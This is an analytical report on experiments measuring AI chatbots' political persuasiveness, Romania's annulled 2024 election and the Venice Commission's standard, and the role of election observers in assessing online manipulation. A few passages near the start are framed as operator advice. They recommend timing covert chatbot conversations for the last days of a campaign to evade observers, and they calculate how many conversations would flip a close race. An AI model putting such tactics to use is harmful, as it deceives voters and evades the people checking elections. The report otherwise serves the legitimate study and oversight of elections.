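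A third set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 participants and measured how far text chats with AI or human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers, moved their opinions. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 14.

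The AI's main advantage appears to have been how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. Observers therefore shouldn't expect voters to report a chatbot that misleads them.

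All three projects checked whether the effects lasted:

| Experiment | Subject | Effect soon after the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36% to 42% of one model's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British political issues | 12.9 points among people who were surveyed again | 1.9 points after a median of 10 months |

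In the 2026 follow-up, the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining 1.9 points could still matter in a close race, but most of its effect had faded. An operator would therefore do best to hold conversations in the last days of a campaign, when observers have the least time to discover them.

### From a paid conversation to a campaign

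Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, expected a conversation and were paid. Most voters can ignore a political message from a stranger. Both teams led by Hackenburg warn that the long, information-heavy conversations that worked best may be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The experiments also had no opponents arguing back, as there would be in a real campaign.

Suppose an operator's AI accounts message 1 million people in a country where 7 million vote. If 5% of the people messaged have a ten-minute conversation, and 5% of those switch to the operator's candidate, 50,000 conversations produce 2,500 switched votes. If the other candidate would otherwise have won a two-candidate race by one percentage point, or 70,000 votes, the operator would need 35,000 switchers to erase that lead, because each switch narrows it by two votes. That would take 700,000 such conversations,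 or 2.1 million if they took place a month before the vote and only a third of the effect lasted.

Most networks of fake accounts cannot reach such numbers, but a popular chatbot with a slant might, because voters already ask it questions.

A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on what people believe about it. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral and revealed only afterwards that they had instructed it to persuade, so the chatbot was more like a hidden bot than a party's official one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased. The American results may therefore overstate how persuasive a bot on a party's website would be.

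Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. In the 2025 British experiments, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages and messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring also made little difference in the British experiments, never adding more than one point. An operator without personal data on voters would therefore lose very little persuasive effect.

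There is some evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Giving away part of a small bonus minutes after a conversation is also much easier than going to a polling station and voting against one's usual party.

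A mission can use these experiments to argue that AI persuasion is possible and deserves attention, but it cannot estimate lost votes by multiplying a 5-point effect from a Canadian experiment by the number of people who saw a network's posts.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

Researchers have occasionally been able to study exposure to a real operation. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds.

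About 1% of the users, or roughly 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70% of the exposure. Exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. Users saw far more from ordinary news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to those accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

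The study is good evidence that the tweets did not move large numbers of people, but it cannot rule out a small effect. Trump won the decisive states of Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by about 78,000 votes combined, and a national sample of 1,500 is far too small to detect a shift of that size. The study also covered only one platform and did not examine the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and leaked.

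Its findings are compatible with those of the chatbot experiments, because scrolling past a tweet is very different from arguing for ten minutes with a chatbot that responds to each objection. They are also a reason to check who saw an operation's material before relying on total views. Ten million views from a candidate's most loyal supporters might change fewer votes than 200,000 from undecided voters.

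### Romania's annulled election

Romania's presidential election of 2024 is the best-known case in which a court annulled a vote because of an online campaign. In the first round on 24 November, Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist whom most polls had put in single figures, came first with 22.9%. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, took the other place in the runoff with 19.2%, only 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

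Georgescu's success followed a wave of promotion on TikTok. Calabrese and Müller report that its funding sources were opaque and that the videos lacked the political label that Romanian law required. TikTok prohibits political advertising but did not remove the videos. Research cited by Calabrese and Müller found that TikTok's recommendations heavily favoured Georgescu. TikTok replied that the tests did not reflect what real users saw. Investigators found similar campaigns on Google, Telegram and Meta's platforms.

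Observers and civic groups had publicly documented very little of this before the vote. ODIHR's two advisers had visited in April, seven months before the surge. The Romanian think tank Expert Forum described the growth of Georgescu's TikTok account as sudden and artificial, but its analysis drew wide attention only after the vote. A mission that used polls to choose which accounts to follow could easily have given Georgescu little attention until the last two weeks.

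On 28 November the Constitutional Court ordered a recount of all the ballots, and on 2 December it confirmed the result. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified papers from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. According to these papers, about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted Georgescu had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu. The papers compared the methods with those of Russian operations elsewhere but contained little direct evidence that Moscow had run this one.

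On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, two days before the planned runoff. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) summarises the court's reasons. The court found that voters had been manipulated, and equality of opportunity between candidates distorted, through the "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence". It also cited undeclared campaign funding. Its decision did not explicitly mention foreign influence, although it referred to Romania's sovereignty.

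### Who paid, and how much was AI

Later findings complicated the idea of a single foreign sponsor. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own presidential candidate. Influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anybody, and many commenters supplied Georgescu's name. The party confirmed paying for a campaign but denied intending to help Georgescu.

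In March 2025 prosecutors detained Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman they suspected of making the $381,000 in payments. Peșchir denied wrongdoing. In a matter separate from the payments for the videos, prosecutors indicted Georgescu in September 2025 over an alleged attempt to overthrow the constitutional order after the annulment.

None of this rules out a Russian role, since several sponsors can support the same candidate for different reasons. But a mission that wrote in December 2024 that "Russia paid for the TikTok campaign" would have been wrong about at least part of it, while a finding that "somebody paid influencers, and viewers were not told who" would still be correct.

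Generative AI seems to have played a small part, so it is misleading to say that deepfakes overturned the election. The methods described in the declassified papers were mainly paid influencers, old accounts that suddenly became active, and coordinated comments, none of which requires AI. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in a broad sense and may have spread the campaign more than any synthetic video did, but it ranks posts and does not create them. The court named AI among its reasons without distinguishing between ranking posts and generating them. Nobody has published a reliable count of AI-generated posts in the 2024 campaign.

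### The rerun of May 2025

In March 2025, the election authorities barred Georgescu from standing again. In the new first round on 4 May, George Simion, another nationalist, won 41.0%. Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, came second, then beat Simion in the runoff on 18 May with 53.6%.

The rerun was not a test of what would have happened without the TikTok campaign, because the list of candidates had changed, voters knew about the scandal, and some were angry about the annulment. Inauthentic accounts were also still active. Democracy Reporting International's *Report March 2026* (2026) found that 35.2% of the impersonation accounts it identified before the rerun supported Georgescu, who was no longer a candidate.

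The results are evidence against the explanation that the operation created most of the demand for a nationalist candidate. Georgescu and Simion together won 36.8% in November 2024, and Simion alone won 41.0% in the rerun, after the authorities had exposed the campaign. The operation may still have helped Georgescu win votes from Simion and others.

### What proof the Venice Commission asks for

The Venice Commission is the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. After the annulment, the president of the Council's parliamentary assembly asked it when a constitutional court may invalidate an election. The commission answered in general terms in January 2025 and declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case.

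Under the Commission's central test, the court must base its decision on clearly established facts that prove significant irregularities, and those irregularities must be serious enough that they "may have affected the outcome". The Commission wants a high threshold but says requiring proof of an actual effect would set "too high a hurdle". Countries differ on how likely the effect must be. The Commission lists Romania and Norway among those where it must be more likely than not, while Estonia, Mexico and others require only that it be possible.

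An irregularity's effect is easier to assess when the number of affected votes is known. If officials lose 500 ballots in a district that a candidate won by 2,000 votes, the loss could not have changed the winner there. There is no such count for a breach of campaign rules, but the Commission still thinks courts need the power to annul an election over gross violations, because otherwise the rules would have no force. It expects judges in these cases to be particularly open about their evidence and reasoning.

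The Commission separates what candidates say online from how they pay for it. Campaign messages usually fall under freedom of expression, and the Commission finds it "hard to see" how their form and content could justify annulling an election. Funding and transparency rules apply online as they do elsewhere. Doing well on social media does not in itself break any rule, and a judge has to decide whether support from other people violated the law.

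The Commission says a decision must identify the violations and the evidence precisely. It "must not be based solely on classified intelligence", which judges may use only as context, because otherwise the public could not verify the reasons. People affected by the decision must be able to submit arguments and evidence. When a court acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, the court itself must show why it believes the irregularities may have affected the outcome.

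### The Romanian case against that standard

| What the standard requires | What the Romanian authorities had |
|---|---|
| Clearly established irregularities | Promotion without political labels, which anyone could see, and a candidate who declared no campaign spending |
| A possible effect on the outcome | Wide reach on TikTok and a very close race for second place, but no published estimate of changed votes |
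| Evidence that the public can verify | Intelligence papers, declassified two days before the ruling, without most of the underlying records |
| A chance for those affected to respond | Two days between the publication of the papers and the ruling |

The case is strongest on campaign finance. Georgescu reported spending nothing, while others were evidently paying to promote him. Even here, the court needed to explain why this support counted as part of his campaign, since a candidate may not know who is paying for favourable videos.

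Publishing the intelligence papers met the Commission's demand for transparency only in part. The papers were no longer secret on 6 December, so the public could read the documents the court relied on. But they contained conclusions about accounts and payments without the data behind them, so an outside researcher could not check whether the 25,000 accounts had acted together.

Whether the campaign may have affected the outcome depends on what "may" means. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes and Ciolacu, in third place, about 1.77 million. For Georgescu to miss the runoff, some 350,000 of his voters, or about one in six, would have had to stay at home or choose minor candidates. Lasconi beat Ciolacu for second place by 2,740 votes. If the campaign took at least 2,741 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it decided who would face Georgescu.

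The operation could have changed the result, but nobody has shown that it more likely than not did, which is the test the Commission attributes to Romania. The gap between the polls and the result is not enough to show this, since some late deciders may simply have liked what Georgescu said.

APADOR-CH, a Romanian human rights group, argues in its *Venice Commission* commentary that the annulment violated several democratic standards. This is the group's own interpretation of the report. The authorities seem to have had good evidence of unlawful promotion, weaker public evidence of coordination, and no measurement of the effect on votes. The court may have been right that the election was unfair, but it did not give the public enough evidence to check whether annulment was justified.

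### Fair conditions instead of changed votes

Observers do not have to decide whether to annul an election. They already judge elections by whether candidates compete on fair terms and voters form their opinions freely, a standard that does not depend on whether votes changed. The Venice Commission describes these two conditions as the purposes of campaign rules. It applies equality of opportunity to candidates' use of digital technologies and AI, and says that voters' freedom to form an opinion includes access to the information they need to decide.

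This standard gives a mission questions it can investigate, in place of an unanswerable one about voters' minds. Observers can check whether paid material named its sponsor, whether accounts misrepresented who ran them, whether rivals had time to respond to a false claim, and whether platforms and officials applied the same rules to every candidate.

A mission in Romania could have written, from evidence available at the time: "Influencers promoted a candidate in videos that carried no political label. The candidate declared no spending. Voters could not tell who was paying, and TikTok did not enforce its own ban on political advertising. We cannot estimate how many votes this changed." A reader could check each of the first three sentences, and the later discoveries about who paid would not have contradicted them.

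The same standard applies to the authorities. A mission that criticised the hidden funding in 2024 would also have had to examine the rerun, including whether Georgescu had a fair chance to contest the decision that barred him. Barring the leading candidate affects voters' choice more directly than videos do, so the authorities need strong reasons for it.

Its weakness is that almost any campaign is unfair to somebody. One fake account with 12 followers breaches a platform's rules but does not prevent a country's voters from forming their opinions freely. Observers therefore need to judge severity by how many voters the material reached, how well its source was hidden, how close to the vote it appeared, and whether anyone corrected it. The researchers who called the Dutch election of 2025 free and fair made this kind of judgment. EUobserver reports that the interference they weighed also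 included 550 accounts in Nigeria, Ghana and Ivory Coast that engaged with Dutch election content on X.

Reach still matters under this standard because it measures how many voters were exposed to the deception. If 3 million people saw videos with a hidden sponsor, all of them lacked information that the law entitled them to, even if the videos changed no one's vote.

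## Whether this is a task for observers

Observers can judge whether an online campaign was fair without knowing how many votes it changed, but people disagree about whether they should try. Observers have little time or money for the work, and a mistaken finding could harm the election they came to assess.

### The argument from voters' rights

The argument for observers taking on this work is that voters have a right to form their opinions free of "manipulative interference", and that observers assess the whole election against rights of this kind. If both premises are true, observers who ignore covert manipulation are leaving out part of their job.

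Under the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 25, voters should be able to form their opinions free of violence, threats, compulsion, inducement and manipulative interference. Observers already report vote-buying and threats against voters without having to prove that either changed the result, so they have no obvious reason to treat covert manipulation differently.

However, the committee did not define "manipulative", and much ordinary campaigning plays on people's emotions. EODS offers a narrower reading, in which voters have a right "if not to be shielded from, then to be informed about" online manipulation. This reading fits fake accounts and hidden sponsors well, because they keep voters from knowing who is speaking, and it doesn't require anyone to delete a post.

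The second premise is less controversial, since observers accepted a broad mandate in the 2005 Declaration of Principles. But observers can fulfil a duty to assess manipulation without detecting every case of it, just as they can assess the security of ballot papers without running a forensic laboratory. A mission with no monitoring software can examine whether the law requires sponsors to identify themselves, whether the regulator enforces it, and whether platforms respond to complaints. The argument therefore shows that missions should cover the subject, but not that each one needs its own unit for finding fake accounts.

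### Too little time and too few staff

Missions arrive weeks before the vote with only a few social media analysts, so they will miss most of what a careful operator hides. They also miss most of what happens in polling stations, so they report how many stations they visited. They can similarly publish which platforms, accounts and dates they covered online. The comparison is imperfect because observers know how many polling stations a country has but not how many hidden accounts there are.

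Missions can do some of the work before the monitors arrive. EODS asks the EU's exploratory mission to review the country's laws on online expression and study which platforms matter there.

Citizen groups can cover the months that a mission misses, and ODIHR relied on them in Moldova. But a mission that repeats a group's findings is vouching for them, so it should check a sample. Suppose a group lists 1,000 accounts it considers fake. A mission analyst picks 50 at random, spends half an hour on each, and agrees that 46 are fake. After about three days' work, the mission can report that its analyst would probably agree with 81% to 97% of the list. This check would not cover fake accounts that the group had missed.

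### Judging conduct without judging opinions

EU missions stay out of most political arguments by assessing whether behaviour is deceptive, not whether claims are true. But EODS also tells them to monitor "polarising and divisive narratives", and a candidate can polarise voters with an accurate speech given openly. Deciding which messages are divisive is a political judgment, so critics have a good case against this part of the work, even though EODS may be right that highly polarised debates favour extreme messages and silence moderate voices. Missions could limit themselves to describing divisive messages, since EODS already separates describing online content from assessing it against international standards.

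A neutral test can still produce one-sided results. Most of the impersonation accounts that Democracy Reporting International found before Germany's 2025 election imitated or supported the AfD. An honest report had to include this finding, even though the party's supporters might see it as an attack. Observers have the same difficulty when one party's activists do most of the ballot stuffing. Their best defence is to publish how they searched, so that readers can check whether every contestant got the same scrutiny.

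### Findings as a pretext for censorship or annulment

State authorities often use laws against terrorism, defamation or false news to target online activists, according to EODS. If a mission reports that hidden networks are spreading false claims about the election commission and recommends a tougher law on disinformation, the government could quote the mission to justify blocking a messaging app or arresting a blogger.

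NDI warns citizen observers about recommendations that authoritarian governments could use to increase censorship. It advises them to refer to the usual human rights tests, under which any restriction on speech must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. EODS tells missions to avoid recommendations that are vague enough to be misinterpreted or that nobody in the country supports.

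NDI is too optimistic when it considers transparency and accountability, which it prefers to recommend, "very difficult to exploit". A government could describe a law requiring everyone to post under their legal name as transparency, and the law would expose dissidents. EODS notes that Meta may withhold advertisers' identities in some countries for security reasons. Observers can reduce the danger by asking for disclosure from parties, paid influencers and platforms, but not from people who post their own opinions without pay.

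Since Romania's annulled election, observers also have to expect losing candidates to cite their reports in court. They can limit misuse by publishing the evidence for each finding, their confidence in it, and whether they assessed any effect on votes. A losing candidate could do much less with "We found 40 linked accounts with 9,000 views in total and did not assess their effect" than with "massive online manipulation". Someone acting in bad faith can still quote a report selectively, but if observers published nothing, that person could cite a politician or an anonymous intelligence source instead.

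### Whether warnings do harm

Warnings about AI may reduce trust in a trustworthy election. In the South Korean experiment, a hypothetical academic's claim of fraud made voters less confident. That experiment concerned fraud, not deepfakes, but voters could plausibly react the same way to an alarming statement from a respected mission.

Observers can't easily avoid the subject of AI. NDI expects journalists to ask them about it and wants them to be able to answer without adding to "unnecessary panic". It advises observers to base their recommendations on how people use the technology rather than on fears about how people might use it.

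The most useful finding is usually a measure of how common AI-generated content was. Voters learn more from "Nine of the 300 most-viewed posts we coded were AI-generated, and none concerned voting procedures" than from "AI poses a serious threat to this election". Missions should publish low figures as readily as high ones. If they observed ten elections but released figures only for the two with the most AI content, readers would reasonably think those two were typical.

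A mission can also spread a fake by condemning it. If a video has had 300 views, mentioning it at a press conference may give it its first large audience. The mission can count the video in its totals without repeating the claim, unless voters need a correction, such as when the video gives the wrong election date.

### Citizen groups and foreign missions

NDI considers citizen observers better placed than foreign ones to monitor generative AI, but EU missions do their own monitoring and exchange information on foreign manipulation with other EU bodies.

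| | Citizen observers | EU missions |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the country | Permanent | Mostly the weeks around the vote |
| Local language and slang | Their own | Mainly through national staff |
| Foreign operations | NDI advises "special attention" | Information from other EU bodies |
| Invitation from the government | Not needed for monitoring public posts | Needed |
| Likely accusation of bias | Party sympathies or foreign funding | The EU's foreign policy |

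NDI is persuasive about language and time, but citizen observers also live under the government they assess. In Zambia, governing-party activists chased some of them away from counts. Foreign observers can publish and go home, so they can more easily report what a local group would be afraid to say. NDI says citizen groups' knowledge can help international observers, so the two can work together.

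NDI's advice on foreign operations is less sensible. NDI asks citizen groups, which usually have much less money than EU missions, to watch for operations that those missions cannot monitor directly. A citizen group may notice a news site that no local journalist has heard of, but it has no more access than a mission does to the payment and login records that could show who runs the site.

### What the exchange does to a mission's independence

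An EU mission that receives information from other EU bodies can learn about operations it would not have found by itself. But the EU has interests in many of the countries where it observes elections, and EODS's guidelines set out no safeguards for this exchange.

The most obvious danger is that the mission repeats a claim it can't check. Suppose an EU delegation, the EU's equivalent of an embassy, tells the mission five days before the vote that Moscow runs 300 accounts promoting the opposition candidate. The mission's analysts confirm that the accounts have invented names and joined in the same week, but find no link to Moscow. They could report the network as their own finding and attribute the claim about Moscow to the delegation. If they wrote that "observers identified a Russian network", the opposition would have good reason to complain.

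Selection bias is harder to notice. Suppose that eight foreign operations support the opposition and eight support the government, but EU bodies track only the country behind the first eight. The mission would hear only about the operations supporting the opposition. Even if every report were accurate, the mission would give voters a false picture.

Observers also pass information to EU diplomats. If this includes data about local activists, a hostile government could accuse the observers of gathering intelligence, and local groups might stop talking to them.

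A mission could reduce these risks by keeping a log of what it receives and from whom, and by telling readers which findings began with a tip from an EU body. It could ask its EU contacts about operations that help any contestant, including those the EU would prefer to win. It could also refuse to pass on names or unpublished data unless there is a threat of violence. These steps would not make the mission independent of the EU, which pays for it, but outsiders could see how much of its assessment relied on EU information.

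### The US refusal in 2026

International observers also need an invitation, and the United States did not invite the OSCE to observe its midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The OSCE had observed 12 federal elections there since 2002, including six midterms. ODIHR (2026) said the decision was not in line with the 1990 Copenhagen Document, which commits OSCE states to invite observers from one another. The United States had sponsored the initiative that led to ODIHR's creation, according to the Helsinki Commission's *OSCE Election Observation* (2004).

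Russia had done the same a few weeks earlier, when it failed to invite observers to its parliamentary elections. ODIHR objected in *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern* (2026). Both governments departed from the same commitment, but this does not make their elections equally fair.

US officials gave two reasons for not inviting OSCE observers to the midterms. Hindustan Times' *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms* (2026) quotes a State Department official giving one of them, that the OSCE should "focus its limited resources" where they would have the greatest impact. This is partly reasonable, because many journalists, lawyers and researchers already examine US elections. But the US government was also pressing the OSCE to cut its budget, according to CP24's *Europe security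 body says monitors not invited to U.S. elections* (2026), so it was contributing to the shortage of resources that its official cited.

In *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*, Heilprin (2026) reports the White House's argument that American citizens would observe American elections. NDI's case for citizen observers partly supports this view. However, citizens and foreigners can observe the same election, and they had done so in the United States for more than two decades. Hindustan Times reports that the Justice Department planned to send its own monitors. They would work for an administration whose party was competing for control of Congress, so they could not replace nonpartisan observers.

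The refusal prevented ODIHR from starting its work. According to an ODIHR spokesperson in *These international observers have monitored US elections for decades* (Cohen, 2026), the office sends a needs assessment mission only after it receives an invitation. Analysts in Warsaw could still have read public posts about the midterms, but foreign officials who monitored a country's political debate without its consent would be easy to accuse of interference, a problem citizen groups do not have.

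The loss was probably small for detecting individual fakes, because others documented cases such as the false video about James Talarico in Texas. But the country did lose an outside assessment of the whole election, including changes in its rules since 2024.

### Cooperation from governments and companies

Observers depend on other bodies to trace an operation to its source, and in the United States some of those bodies were weaker by November 2026. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that the administration had cut staff and dismantled centres that tracked foreign disinformation. The Brennan Center often opposes the administration, but *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes weakening cooperation among the federal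 government, the states and industry.

The damage varied from place to place. The Toda Peace Institute's *Electoral Integrity and the 2026 United States Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that rural counties had relied heavily on federal help with election security, and that state and private projects filled the gap unevenly. Much of that help concerned cybersecurity, a separate problem from fake accounts. A federal agency would not have been neutral on foreign influence, but its evidence would have given journalists and observers something to check.

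Observers also need governments to pay attention to their findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026) notes that US law makes promoting democracy a "principal" goal of foreign policy. Yet Newsday reports that a State Department cable told diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections. The cable also requires them to get permission from senior officials in Washington before amplifying outside groups' findings, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Administration Tells Embassies to Rein in Criticism of Foreign Elections*. A government that ignores a mission's report therefore has less reason to fear criticism from Washington.

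Companies have made few lasting commitments. In 2024, 27 of them signed an accord in Munich to detect deceptive AI content about elections and be open about how they dealt with it. The accord covered only that year's elections, and NDI says nobody has renewed it.

### Who pays

NDI gives no figures for the decline in funding for citizen observation. Its own guide depended on a grant from Sweden's development agency. Foreign grants keep many groups working, but a hostile government can use the money to portray its recipients as agents of another country.

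A group that already follows social media can monitor AI content fairly cheaply, because a small team can do most of the work from one office. It still needs analysts who read every relevant language, subscriptions to chatbots and monitoring tools, and support for staff who spend months looking at abusive material. Those costs are much harder to meet if the group is also losing the grants that pay its rent and salaries.

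A group with a shrinking budget also has to consider what it would give up. NDI suggests ranking AI risks by how likely they are and how many voters they would affect, and a group could rank its other work the same way. If officials have a record of changing results, the group should probably pay for a parallel vote tabulation first, since it can produce strong evidence of a problem that is likely to recur. If people trust the count but anonymous accounts dominate the campaign, two social media analysts may be more useful than another hundred observers at polling stations.
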